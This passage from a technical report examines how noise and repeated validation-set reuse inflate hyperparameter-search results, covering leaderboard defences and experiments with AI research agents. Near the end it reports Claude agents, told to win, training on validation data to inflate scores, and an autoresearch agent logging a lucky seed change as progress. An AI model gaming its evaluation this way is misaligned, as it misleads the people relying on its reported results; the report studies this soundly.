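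They also found that the noise was up to three times as large at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes (the batch size is the number of text samples used for each update of the weights). This is a problem for any search because a noisy configuration is more likely to get an exceptionally good score than a steady one of the same quality. When they repeated a search over learning rates and batch sizes with four seeds, the best batch size switched between 32 and 64 depending on the seed. Fitting a smooth curve through all the scores and taking its lowest point cut the standard deviation of the chosen batch size from 18.5 to 6.6, because the fit uses neighbouring scores to reduce the effect of noise in each one.

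*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separately measured how initial weights and data order affect the loss of a model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 across five runs with different initial weights and 0.0072 across five with different data orders. Changing both gave 0.0082, less than the 0.0105 or so expected if the two effects were independent and additive. Either change alone seems to produce most of the variation, with the other adding little. With a standard deviation of 0.0082, the best of 100 runs that differed only in these two ways would have a loss about 0.02 lower than a typical run.

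Some language-model training is less noisy. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports very little variation over five seeds for a 111-million-parameter model. The exception was training at the highest learning rate without lowering it over time, where the loss sometimes spiked and the model didn't fully recover.

Whether noise of this size matters depends on the gain a researcher wants to detect. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas tested eight changes to a model with 163 million parameters, one run each, then reran his unchanged baseline with two other seeds. Changing only the seed lowered the test loss from 3.692 to 3.673 and 3.654, improvements of 0.018 and 0.038. Limiting the size of weight updates (gradient clipping) had gained only 0.014. The largest gain, 0.090 from a better learning-rate schedule, was well outside the range of the three seeds.

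His original baseline was the worst of the three, which made every change he had compared with it look better. He retrained it with the original seed on another machine and got identical weights, so the differences came from the random choices, not the hardware. Initial weights seemed to matter more than later randomness. The loss varied by 0.017 when he changed only the initial weights and by 0.011 when he changed only the later randomness, though each figure comes from just three runs.

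Model size can also affect whether a gain stands out from the noise. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) introduces a model design that reuses its layers in a loop and compares it with the Transformer, the standard design for language models. At 191 million parameters, the new design's loss differed from the Transformer's by −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064 across three seeds, so a researcher who ran only the second seed would have found the new design slightly worse. At 374 million parameters, the differences were −0.0227 and −0.0261 across two seeds, which are much harder to attribute to chance.

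Scores on question benchmarks can be noisy because a benchmark may have only a thousand questions. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over three seeds. The method under test, which first trains a model on artificial symbol sequences, raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points, but its effect on a single grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Scores on individual tasks vary more than averages over many tasks, so picking the most favourable task after seeing the results increases selection bias.

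Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, can be much noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training recipes. They built five more training sets because accuracy did not rise. Then they trained one recipe three times with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between recipes they had been trying to explain, and about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected for a benchmark of that size.

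One of those three runs went badly wrong while the other two gave nearly the same result, which doesn't look like a bell curve. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger sample, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was generally stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in loss and ended with clearly lower accuracy. Such failures do little to inflate the best score in a search, but they can make a researcher discard a good configuration after one unlucky run.

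In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, two models that differed only in seed agreed moderately on individual answers, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their errors therefore overlapped only in part, so testing every trial on the same benchmark cancels some of the noise between trials but far from all of it.

### When luck leads to a worse choice

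An inflated score harms the choice of configuration only when luck puts the wrong one first. In the earlier example, with t = 0.4 and s = 0.3, suppose a new trial beats the current leader by 0.1 points. The true difference is then most likely about 0.06 points, but it is so uncertain that the new leader has a more than 40% chance of being truly worse than the old one. If it leads by 0.5 points, the chance is about 17%. On average the search still moves towards better configurations, but a new leader is often worse than the one it replaces, and this may be true of the final one too.

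Cawley and Talbot (2010) drew wide attention to this problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They used an artificial classification task, for which they could generate unlimited data and so measure the true error. They created 1,000 data sets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each for 100 steps to minimise its cross-validation error. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance features of the 64 points.

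They explain this by distinguishing bias from variance in the selection score. A validation score that is too optimistic by the same amount for every configuration still ranks them correctly, while a score that is right on average but noisy can give almost any configuration the lowest error. Low noise therefore matters at least as much as being right on average when choosing among configurations. Larger validation sets brought the chosen settings closer to the true optimum.

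They then compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version has two hyperparameters, and the flexible version has one for each input variable plus one more. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible one did better on only one, because its extra hyperparameters gave the search more ways to fit the noise. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training examples, the flexible version reached the better selection score but misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

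Cawley and Talbot also showed that biased evaluation can make one of several similarly performing classifiers look significantly better. They compared three closely related classifiers, retuning each one for every split of the data, and the average ranks over 13 data sets were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then evaluated just one of the three with a common shortcut, tuning on the first five splits and reusing the median settings for the rest. Its average rank improved to 1.23, compared with 2.38 for each of the others, and the difference was significant on a standard test. In another comparison, they tuned once on all the data before cross-validating, so the test examples had already influenced the settings. This made the error look lower on all 13 data sets, by up to 1.2 percentage points.

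### How often overtuning happens

Schneider and colleagues defined the problem precisely and measured how often it occurs. They call the configuration with the best validation score so far the incumbent. Overtuning is the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point. It is zero if the search has never replaced an incumbent with one that has a higher true error. Meta-overfitting is the true error of the current incumbent minus its validation error. This gap consists of the selection bias plus any other difference between validation and test data.

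An invented search with four successive leaders makes the difference clear:

| Trial that took the lead | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| 7 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 40 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 300 | 6.5% | 7.3% |

The final leader's meta-overfitting is 0.8 points, the amount by which its validation error understates its true error. Its overtuning is 0.3 points, because its true error is that much higher than the 7.0% of the leader at trial 40. Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the search's largest true improvement over the first configuration, here 1.2 points, to get a relative overtuning of 25%. A value of 100% or more means the final configuration is truly no better than the first.

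A search can have a lot of meta-overfitting and no overtuning. This would happen in the invented search if the last true error were 6.9%. The validation score would still be better than the true error, but the last choice would have the lowest true error so far.

Schneider and colleagues computed relative overtuning for seven public collections of tuning records, which contain both validation and test scores. Every search was random or followed a fixed grid. They left out the roughly 38% of searches that had improved the test score by less than 0.1 points over the first or default configuration, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless results. Of the remaining searches, about 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain, including the roughly 60% that had no overtuning. Another 10% lost all of the gain or more, which they call severe overtuning.

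The average hides large differences between the collections:

| Collections | Overtuning |
|---|---|
| FCNet, LCBench, PD1 | Very little |
| WDTB | Mostly in classification tasks scored by accuracy |
| TabZilla | Mostly with neural networks and in tasks with two classes |
| TabRepo, reshuffling | In more than half of the searches, and severe in more than 15% |

Researchers therefore cannot assume that the 10% figure holds for every search. The test errors are also measured on finite test sets, so the lowest of several is partly due to luck, which makes the measured overtuning somewhat larger than the true amount.

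To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at the reshuffling collection, which covers every combination of learning algorithm, metric, data size and validation method. It contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, using four learning algorithms on ten tasks. More data had the clearest benefit. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation also lowered the odds by almost 40% compared with a single validation set of 20% of the data, but required 25 training runs for each configuration.

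Overtuning was most likely with ROC AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and its odds were about twice those for accuracy. But when overtuning occurred, the loss in performance was larger with accuracy than with ROC AUC, and less than half as large with log loss, which also takes account of how confident each prediction is. Flexible algorithms were more prone to overtuning than simple ones. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a regularised linear model.

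Longer searches also raised the odds, but by less and less. On the fitted curve, the odds peaked after about 380 of the 500 trials and changed little after that, which is consistent with the slow growth of m(k).

In the same records, the selection bias (the winner's test error minus its validation error) averaged 3.0 points for the linear model after 500 trials, scored by accuracy on a single validation set from 500 examples. It was about 0.5 points with 5,000 examples and about 0.2 with repeated cross-validation on the 500 examples.

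If the noise in each configuration's score were independent, the gap would have been much larger. A fifth of 500 examples is 100, and at an accuracy of, say, 80%, the standard error on 100 examples is 4 points, so the best of 500 equally good configurations would look about 12 points too good. The observed gap is smaller mostly because the configurations were scored on the same validation examples and some were really better than others. Schneider and colleagues also retrained each model on all 500 examples before testing it, which lowered the test error and made the gap smaller.

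In the experiment that gave the collection its name, the searches drew a new random validation set for each configuration. This removes the noise that configurations share, which should inflate the winner's score more. With a single validation set per configuration and ROC AUC as the metric, the gap between validation and test scores did grow, by 5.5 points. Yet the odds of overtuning fell by about a quarter in that setting, and the chosen configurations did better on the test data. This is probably because a fixed validation set can favour the same unsuitable configurations throughout a search, and changing the set spreads that risk. Across all settings, however, new validation sets made overtuning slightly more common.

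## Does using one validation set for trial after trial overfit it?

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in random and grid searches. In theory, a search can overfit the validation set much faster when earlier scores guide the choice of each new trial, because every score reveals a little about the validation examples. Researchers who have looked for such overfitting have usually found little, although most of them used large validation sets.

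### Why adaptive choice is worse in theory

Suppose a researcher picks k models before seeing any validation scores, then scores them all on the same n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single model's validation accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large. So with at least 95% probability, every model's validation accuracy is within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of its true accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples, this bound is 1.9 percentage points for one model, 3.3 for 1,000 models and 4.2 for a million. Even a huge number of fixed models does limited damage, because the bound grows only with the square root of log k.

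If the researcher uses the scores to build the next model, the error can grow like √(k/n) instead. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants submit predicted labels for a set of test examples, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on some of them. The attack works on any task with two possible labels:

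1. Submit k lists of labels, each made by tossing a coin for every example.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
3. For each example, take the label that most of the kept lists gave it, and submit the result.

Every one of these lists has a true accuracy of 50%. On a leaderboard with 4,000 examples, luck spreads the scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the lists that survive step 2 average about 50.6%. Each of them is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any leaderboard example, and a majority vote adds up these small advantages. A normal approximation gives these leaderboard scores:

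| Random lists | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 71% | 50% |

Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to raise the bias from 3 points to 21. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the leaderboard score. That score rose far above 50%, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Rounding scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works when they are rounded to the nearest 1.6 points. Kaggle rounded them to five decimal places.

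Many honest researchers try a long list of changes, keep the ones that raised the score and combine them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed what this can do with an artificial dataset of pure noise. It had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass this check by chance. She then built a classifier by adding up the strongest ones, each with the sign of its correlation.

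With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training and validation sets, but it did no better than guessing on a fresh dataset. The analyst had checked every variable on the validation set as a precaution, but then made the mistake of using the same set to score the combination of variables.

### Two ways to reveal less

Dwork and the same colleagues had begun the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Their central idea is that an analyst who learns little about the validation examples can't overfit them by much. The 2015 paper turns this into an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the validation set. It has a threshold T and a budget B, and it treats each model the analyst submits as follows:

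1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the validation set.
2. If the two differ by less than about T, it reports the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the validation score with some random noise added and reduces B by one.
4. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout reports 95% for a model that scores 95% in training and 93% in validation, but close to 91% for one that scores 99% and 91%. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the answers would be almost equally likely if any single validation example were different. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of models an analyst can check may grow exponentially with the number of validation examples, n, as long as far fewer than n² of the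 models overfit. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within 4 points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables had a weak real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout is less suited to large neural networks. Many of them fit their training examples almost perfectly, so their training and validation scores differ by more than any useful threshold, and nearly every check would use up some of the budget.

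The same paper contains a simpler method, SparseValidate, which gives only yes or no answers to questions such as "does this model fail validation?" It stops after m questions or B yes answers. There are at most about m^B possible sequences of answers, so the chance of a misleading result is at most about m^B times what it would be for a question fixed in advance. The method is useful when B is small, because most answers are then no, which reveals little.

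Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies the same kind of counting to leaderboards. It has a step size η and remembers the lowest error it has reported so far:

1. A contestant submits a model, and the Ladder computes its error on the leaderboard examples.
2. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than η, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

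Suppose the best error so far is 6.0% and η is 0.5 points. A model with an error of 5.8% gets the answer 6.0%, and a model with an error of 5.4% gets the answer 5.5%. The error can't fall below zero, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements, however many models the contestant submits, and this keeps the number of possible histories small. Each history determines the next model, so the bound for fixed models applies to all the models the contestant could submit. With a suitable η, the largest error grows like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where the number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm.

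The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Giving accurate answers about every model is much harder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this for many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

Choosing η before a contest starts is hard, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. A new model must beat the best one so far by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two models' errors. For example, if exactly one of the two models is right on 3% of 5,000 images, the required margin is about 0.24 points. Blum and Hardt then adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining only the lists that had lowered the best score. The final score was off by no more than the error expected from the best-scoring of k random lists.

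They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, with a few swaps among the top ten. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary leaderboard.

Other researchers have found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that contestants can severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when it has few examples. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. By this bound, if a team had 30 accounts, as Baidu did in the ImageNet case, the leaderboard would need 30 times as many examples as it would for one account.

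### What happened to heavily reused test sets

These results describe how much overfitting reuse can cause. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet offered a way to check how much it had caused in practice, because researchers had tuned on the same images for almost a decade. Most ImageNet papers both developed and tested their models on its 50,000 validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both collections by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals, matched the mix of keywords, and had two graduate students label them. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels with nearly the same instructions. They then scored published models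 on the old and new images.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

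When models were tested on new images, their accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance can't explain drops this large, since its 95% margin is only about 1 point for 10,000 images. The remaining possible explanations were adaptive overfitting to the old images and some difference between the old and new images.

To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones, which came after more years of tuning on the old images. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newer models' gains should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones.

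The new images were also harder. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool, which differed only in how often workers agreed that an image showed its class. Compared with the old images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that most closely matched the original level of agreement, 3.2 points lower on a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher on the one with the most agreement. Small choices in cleaning the data changed the scores more than a decade of reusing the old images seems to have done.

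The test can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount. It also provides little evidence about small gains. PNASNet led NASNet-A Large by 0.4 points on the old images, but the two tied to one decimal place on the new ones. So the evidence supports the large improvements of those years, but it doesn't settle whether a gain of a few tenths of a point was real.

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of harder images because the site randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part and can adapt to it, but they get no feedback from the private part, which determines the final ranking. The difference between the two scores therefore estimates adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores in 120 classification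 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

In 34 of these contests, the score was accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues found that private and public accuracy were close across all submissions in every contest but one, where the organizers confirmed that the split was not properly random. The largest contest had 35,247 submissions and no visible overfitting. Private and public accuracy agreed less closely among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most adapted to the public part. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public accuracy of these top submissions was about 1 percentage point higher than their private accuracy, at accuracies of around 55%.

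Five of the 34 contests had larger differences, and all five had unusual data. One was the contest with the faulty split. Another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

They also tested whether the differences were larger than a random split would produce. In most of the large contests they were, and they were clearest among the top submissions and least clear among each team's first submission. Mild adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. However, the test assumes that each submission had its own random split, so many similar submissions can make the differences look significant. With hundreds of thousands of examples, it also detects differences too small to matter.

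Kaggle limits how often a team can submit, and thousands of submissions to a contest can come from hundreds of teams. In the photo contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, teams averaged nine submissions each. The 120 contests therefore show that many people making a modest number of attempts each rarely overfit a large test set. They are weaker evidence about one searcher who makes thousands of attempts.

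Determined teams can still overfit a validation set through repeated trials. In a 2014 contest on detecting Higgs bosons in particle-physics data, Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score, and its public results showed a sharp peak that was absent from the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores on Kaggle still generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

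### Why reuse does less harm than it could

One explanation is that researchers try similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By the formula for correlated noise in the previous section, this much agreement reduces selection bias to roughly 60% of what independent errors would produce.

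Mania and colleagues also calculated that with 50,000 images, a researcher can score 257,397 models, each with an accuracy of 75.6%, and still be 95% sure that every score is within 1 percentage point of the truth. Taking the similarity between models into account raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that the researcher fixes the models in advance. If each choice depends on earlier scores, they proved that similarity helps only if a fairly small set of models can stand in for everything the researcher might try. They found high similarity among the models in a large random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, so ordinary tuning has at least some of this protection.

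A validation set is also harder to overfit when the task has more classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that on a task with m equally likely classes, an attacker needs at least about m times as many scores to create the same bias as on a two-class task. An attacker with a good model can do better, because the model often narrows an image's likely labels to two. Their best attack of this kind on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained about 3 points with 5,000 scores. The coin-tossing attack would gain about 7 points on a two-class task with as many examples and scores. The ImageNet attack also combines thousands of deliberately altered predictions, which nobody is likely to do by accident.

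Researchers may also make only limited use of their scores. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the old one, and otherwise ignores the score, is in effect following the Ladder. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) proved tighter limits on overfitting for analysts who give little weight to old results.

The last explanation is that the final recipe is often short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but end up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a learning rate. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed measuring possible overfitting by how much one would have to tell an expert to reproduce the model, if the expert knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set. Suppose a recipe consists of 20 choices with eight options each. Someone could list all 8^20 possible recipes, about 10^18, before seeing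 any validation data. The bound for fixed models then applies to all of them at once, and the largest error is 2.1 points with 50,000 examples or 6.7 points with 5,000. This holds no matter how many trials the search took or how it used the scores, as long as the final recipe is on the list.

### Testing the explanation on AI agents

Unlike a human researcher, a language-model agent can forget the validation scores and start again. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) used this to test whether the recipes that agents find can be described briefly. All the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus running in Claude Code. An explorer agent edited a training program, trained models and requested validation scores, for up to several hundred rounds per task. Each GPU training run was limited to 5 to 10 minutes. Every time the explorer reached a new best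 score, a compressor agent read its logs and described the recipe in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer agent then had access only to that prompt and the training data.

Some of the prompts are terse. One for a sentiment task gives little more than a small pretrained language model, an optimizer, a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 32. The prompts for language modelling are strings of abbreviations that only an expert could understand.

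Bertran and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the explorer's validation result was at most 5% better than the reproducer's. With 32 tokens, 38 of 41 succeeded:

| Task | Validation examples | Successful 32-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
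| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Image generation from CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Language modelling on Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

Doubling the limit to 64 tokens left all these counts unchanged. In a separate test on the language-modelling task, a 16-token prompt preserved the recipe, but an 8-token prompt lost the batch size and other details, and the results got much worse. On six tasks, reproducers given an empty prompt did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts did contain useful information.

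The explorer's validation scores also stayed close to its scores on held-out examples. This is good evidence that agents with ordinary instructions did not overfit these validation sets badly. The evidence is weaker for small gains, because the criterion is loose. If an explorer reaches 94% accuracy, a reproducer with 89.6% still passes, and many reported gains are a tenth of that 4.4-point difference. The mathematical guarantee for short prompts is even looser. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples is about 20 points, because it counts every string of 32 tokens as a possible recipe, including nonsense.

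#### Yes-or-no feedback

In a second experiment, the explorer saw no scores and learned after each trial only whether the model had beaten the best one so far. This is an even stricter version of the Ladder, which reports a rounded score after each improvement. On the unseen examples of all eight tasks, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores, over three runs per task. Most of the useful information in a validation score seems to be whether a change helped.

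The experiment also allows a much tighter guarantee. Suppose the agent gets at most T answers and stops after K improvements. Once its random choices are fixed, its next move depends only on the yes-or-no answers so far, so each sequence of answers leads to one model. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to beat. The number of possible sequences up to the j-th improvement is therefore the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 trials, N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1). The error of the j-th best model is at most √(ln(2N_j/δ_j)/(2n)), where δ_j is the accepted chance that this bound fails.

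For 50 trials, at most seven improvements, 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence overall, the bound is:

| Improvement | Possible sequences of answers | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 |

If the researcher had chosen all 50 models in advance, the largest error would be 2.8 points. Letting the agent adapt therefore adds about 2 points by the seventh improvement, far less than one might expect from the coin-tossing attack. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes T and K before the search begins, rather than choosing them afterwards to make the bound look good.

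Accuracy scores vary less when they are far from 50%, and Bertran and colleagues used this to narrow the intervals for the five classification tasks. The margin for the final CIFAR-10 model shrank from 4.7 to 2.5 points, and margins across all tasks and improvements ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation scores differed from scores on unseen data by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margin in all five cases. Since all the intervals hold at once, a later model's interval that lies entirely above an earlier model's shows that the later model is better.

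#### Agents that were told to win

If short recipes explain the lack of overfitting, a gain specific to the validation examples should disappear in reproduction. To test this, Bertran and colleagues tried to make agents overfit. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy, that earlier agents had got very strong results, and that it should keep pushing. They also let it read the validation examples and their labels. For some tasks they shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet) or mislabelled 8 or 10% of the data.

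The agents soon trained on the validation data. Some mixed it into the training set, some fine-tuned on it at the end, and some switched to it entirely. Of the 102 new best scores, 38 were more than 10% better than the result on unseen examples. Reproducers with 128-token prompts matched none of these 38, but they also failed to match 6 of the other 64, so a failed reproduction is a good warning sign of overfitting but does not prove it.

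The stress test involved a different problem from the gradual overfitting described in theory, because its agents could read the validation labels and learn them directly. A researcher who tunes for months usually sees only scores. The 10% threshold also misses moderate overfitting, so a model that scores 94% on the validation set and 86% on unseen examples would not count.

The study has other limits. The main experiments used at least 5,000 validation examples and kept the labels hidden, and all the agents came from one family of models. The language model may also have seen some of the validation data during training, since several of the datasets are old and public. Information could then reach the reproducer without passing through the prompt. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers needed many rounds to reach their best results and that very short prompts failed, both of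 which would be unexpected if the agents had memorised the answers. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive and that newly collected data would be a better test.

### When reuse is likely to do harm

A small validation set is the clearest warning sign. With 200 examples, the 95% bound is 9.6 points for one fixed model, and adaptive choices make it worse. The Kaggle contests with very small test sets were among the few with large differences, and overtuning was also more common on small datasets.

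Reuse is also risky when the gains are small compared with the noise. Researchers trying to prove a gain of several points can use a validation set of 5,000 examples for quite a long search. But they would need about 690,000 examples to shrink the 4.7-point margin for the seventh improvement to 0.4 points, the size of the gain in the report's opening example. This is a worst-case guarantee, and directly comparing two models on the same examples usually takes far fewer. Still, a long series of small wins on one validation set can be mostly luck, even if the overall progress is real.

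Overfitting also depends on how a researcher or agent uses the scores. Choosing among familiar recipes leaves little room for it. Selecting and weighting hundreds of models by their validation scores comes much closer to the coin-tossing attack, because each model's luck can contribute to the final vote. Two-class tasks are the most exposed to this. The risk rises further when an agent can see which examples a model got wrong, since that tells it far more than one overall score. If the agent can open the file with the labels, it doesn't need to infer them.

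Agents that search in parallel and share what they learn are like one contestant with several accounts. If each agent has its own Ladder, each one adds to what the group knows about the validation set, and the guarantee weakens as the number of agents grows. Blum and Hardt's design allows a single shared Ladder, which would report a score only when an agent beats the group's best result.

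## What happens when AI agents run hundreds or thousands of trials?

In 2026, several groups published results from searches in which AI research agents ran hundreds or thousands of trials. Most of these searches made real progress, but the agents also kept many changes that looked better only by chance.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines that lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model. VentureBeat describes the loop:

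1. The agent reads the training code and thinks of a change, such as a new learning rate or more layers.
2. It edits the code and trains the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It measures the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of unseen text.
4. If the loss is lower than the best so far, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code.

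The limit is in minutes, not training steps, so the agent tunes the program for the GPU it runs on. As adlrocha points out in *Auto-research*, the results therefore don't transfer to other machines.

In one overnight run of 126 trials, the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then let the agent work for two days, in which it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. That model's time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

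At least one change the agent kept only looked better by luck. A Hacker News reader noticed that the last "kept improvement" on the project's chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had trained the same configuration with another seed, got a lower loss and recorded this as progress. Karpathy noted after a later run that seed 137 gave no benefit there. Another earlier gain, from raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training, also failed to reproduce, and he called such gains fragile.

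The loop compares each new score with the score that the current best got when the agent first ran it, so the agent can keep a useless change because of a lucky score. Suppose all 700 changes were useless, and every score was the same true loss plus independent noise. The chance that the i-th score is the lowest so far is then 1/i. Counting the baseline as the first score, the agent would keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6 changes on average, and the last one's score would be about three standard deviations below the true loss.

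Twenty kept changes is well above six, but this doesn't mean 14 were real improvements. After a real improvement larger than the noise, the new best configuration's score reflects only one random draw, so the next useless change has about an even chance of beating it. Lucky changes can then accumulate again until the next real improvement.

The 11% speed-up is better evidence because the agent didn't tune on the larger model, where a lucky seed on the small one would not help. It shows that the 20 changes helped as a group, but some of them may have done nothing.

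One user asked Karpathy whether so many trials would eventually "spoil" the validation set. For language models, lucky random seeds are probably the more immediate problem, since Ajroldi and colleagues traced only about 5% of the variance in validation loss to the limited amount of validation text. When another user asked whether the overnight drop in loss mattered in practice, Karpathy answered that the gains were "real and substantial".

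In the Hacker News thread, Karpathy also argued that autoresearch is very different from hyperparameter tuning, because the agent can rewrite any part of the code and can find a good value by binary search instead of running a whole grid. He conceded that many of its changes adjusted existing hyperparameters. Binary search saves trials but is sensitive to noise. If one unlucky run makes the better half of the range look worse, the agent discards that half and may not return to it.

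### Ten thousand runs of the speedrun

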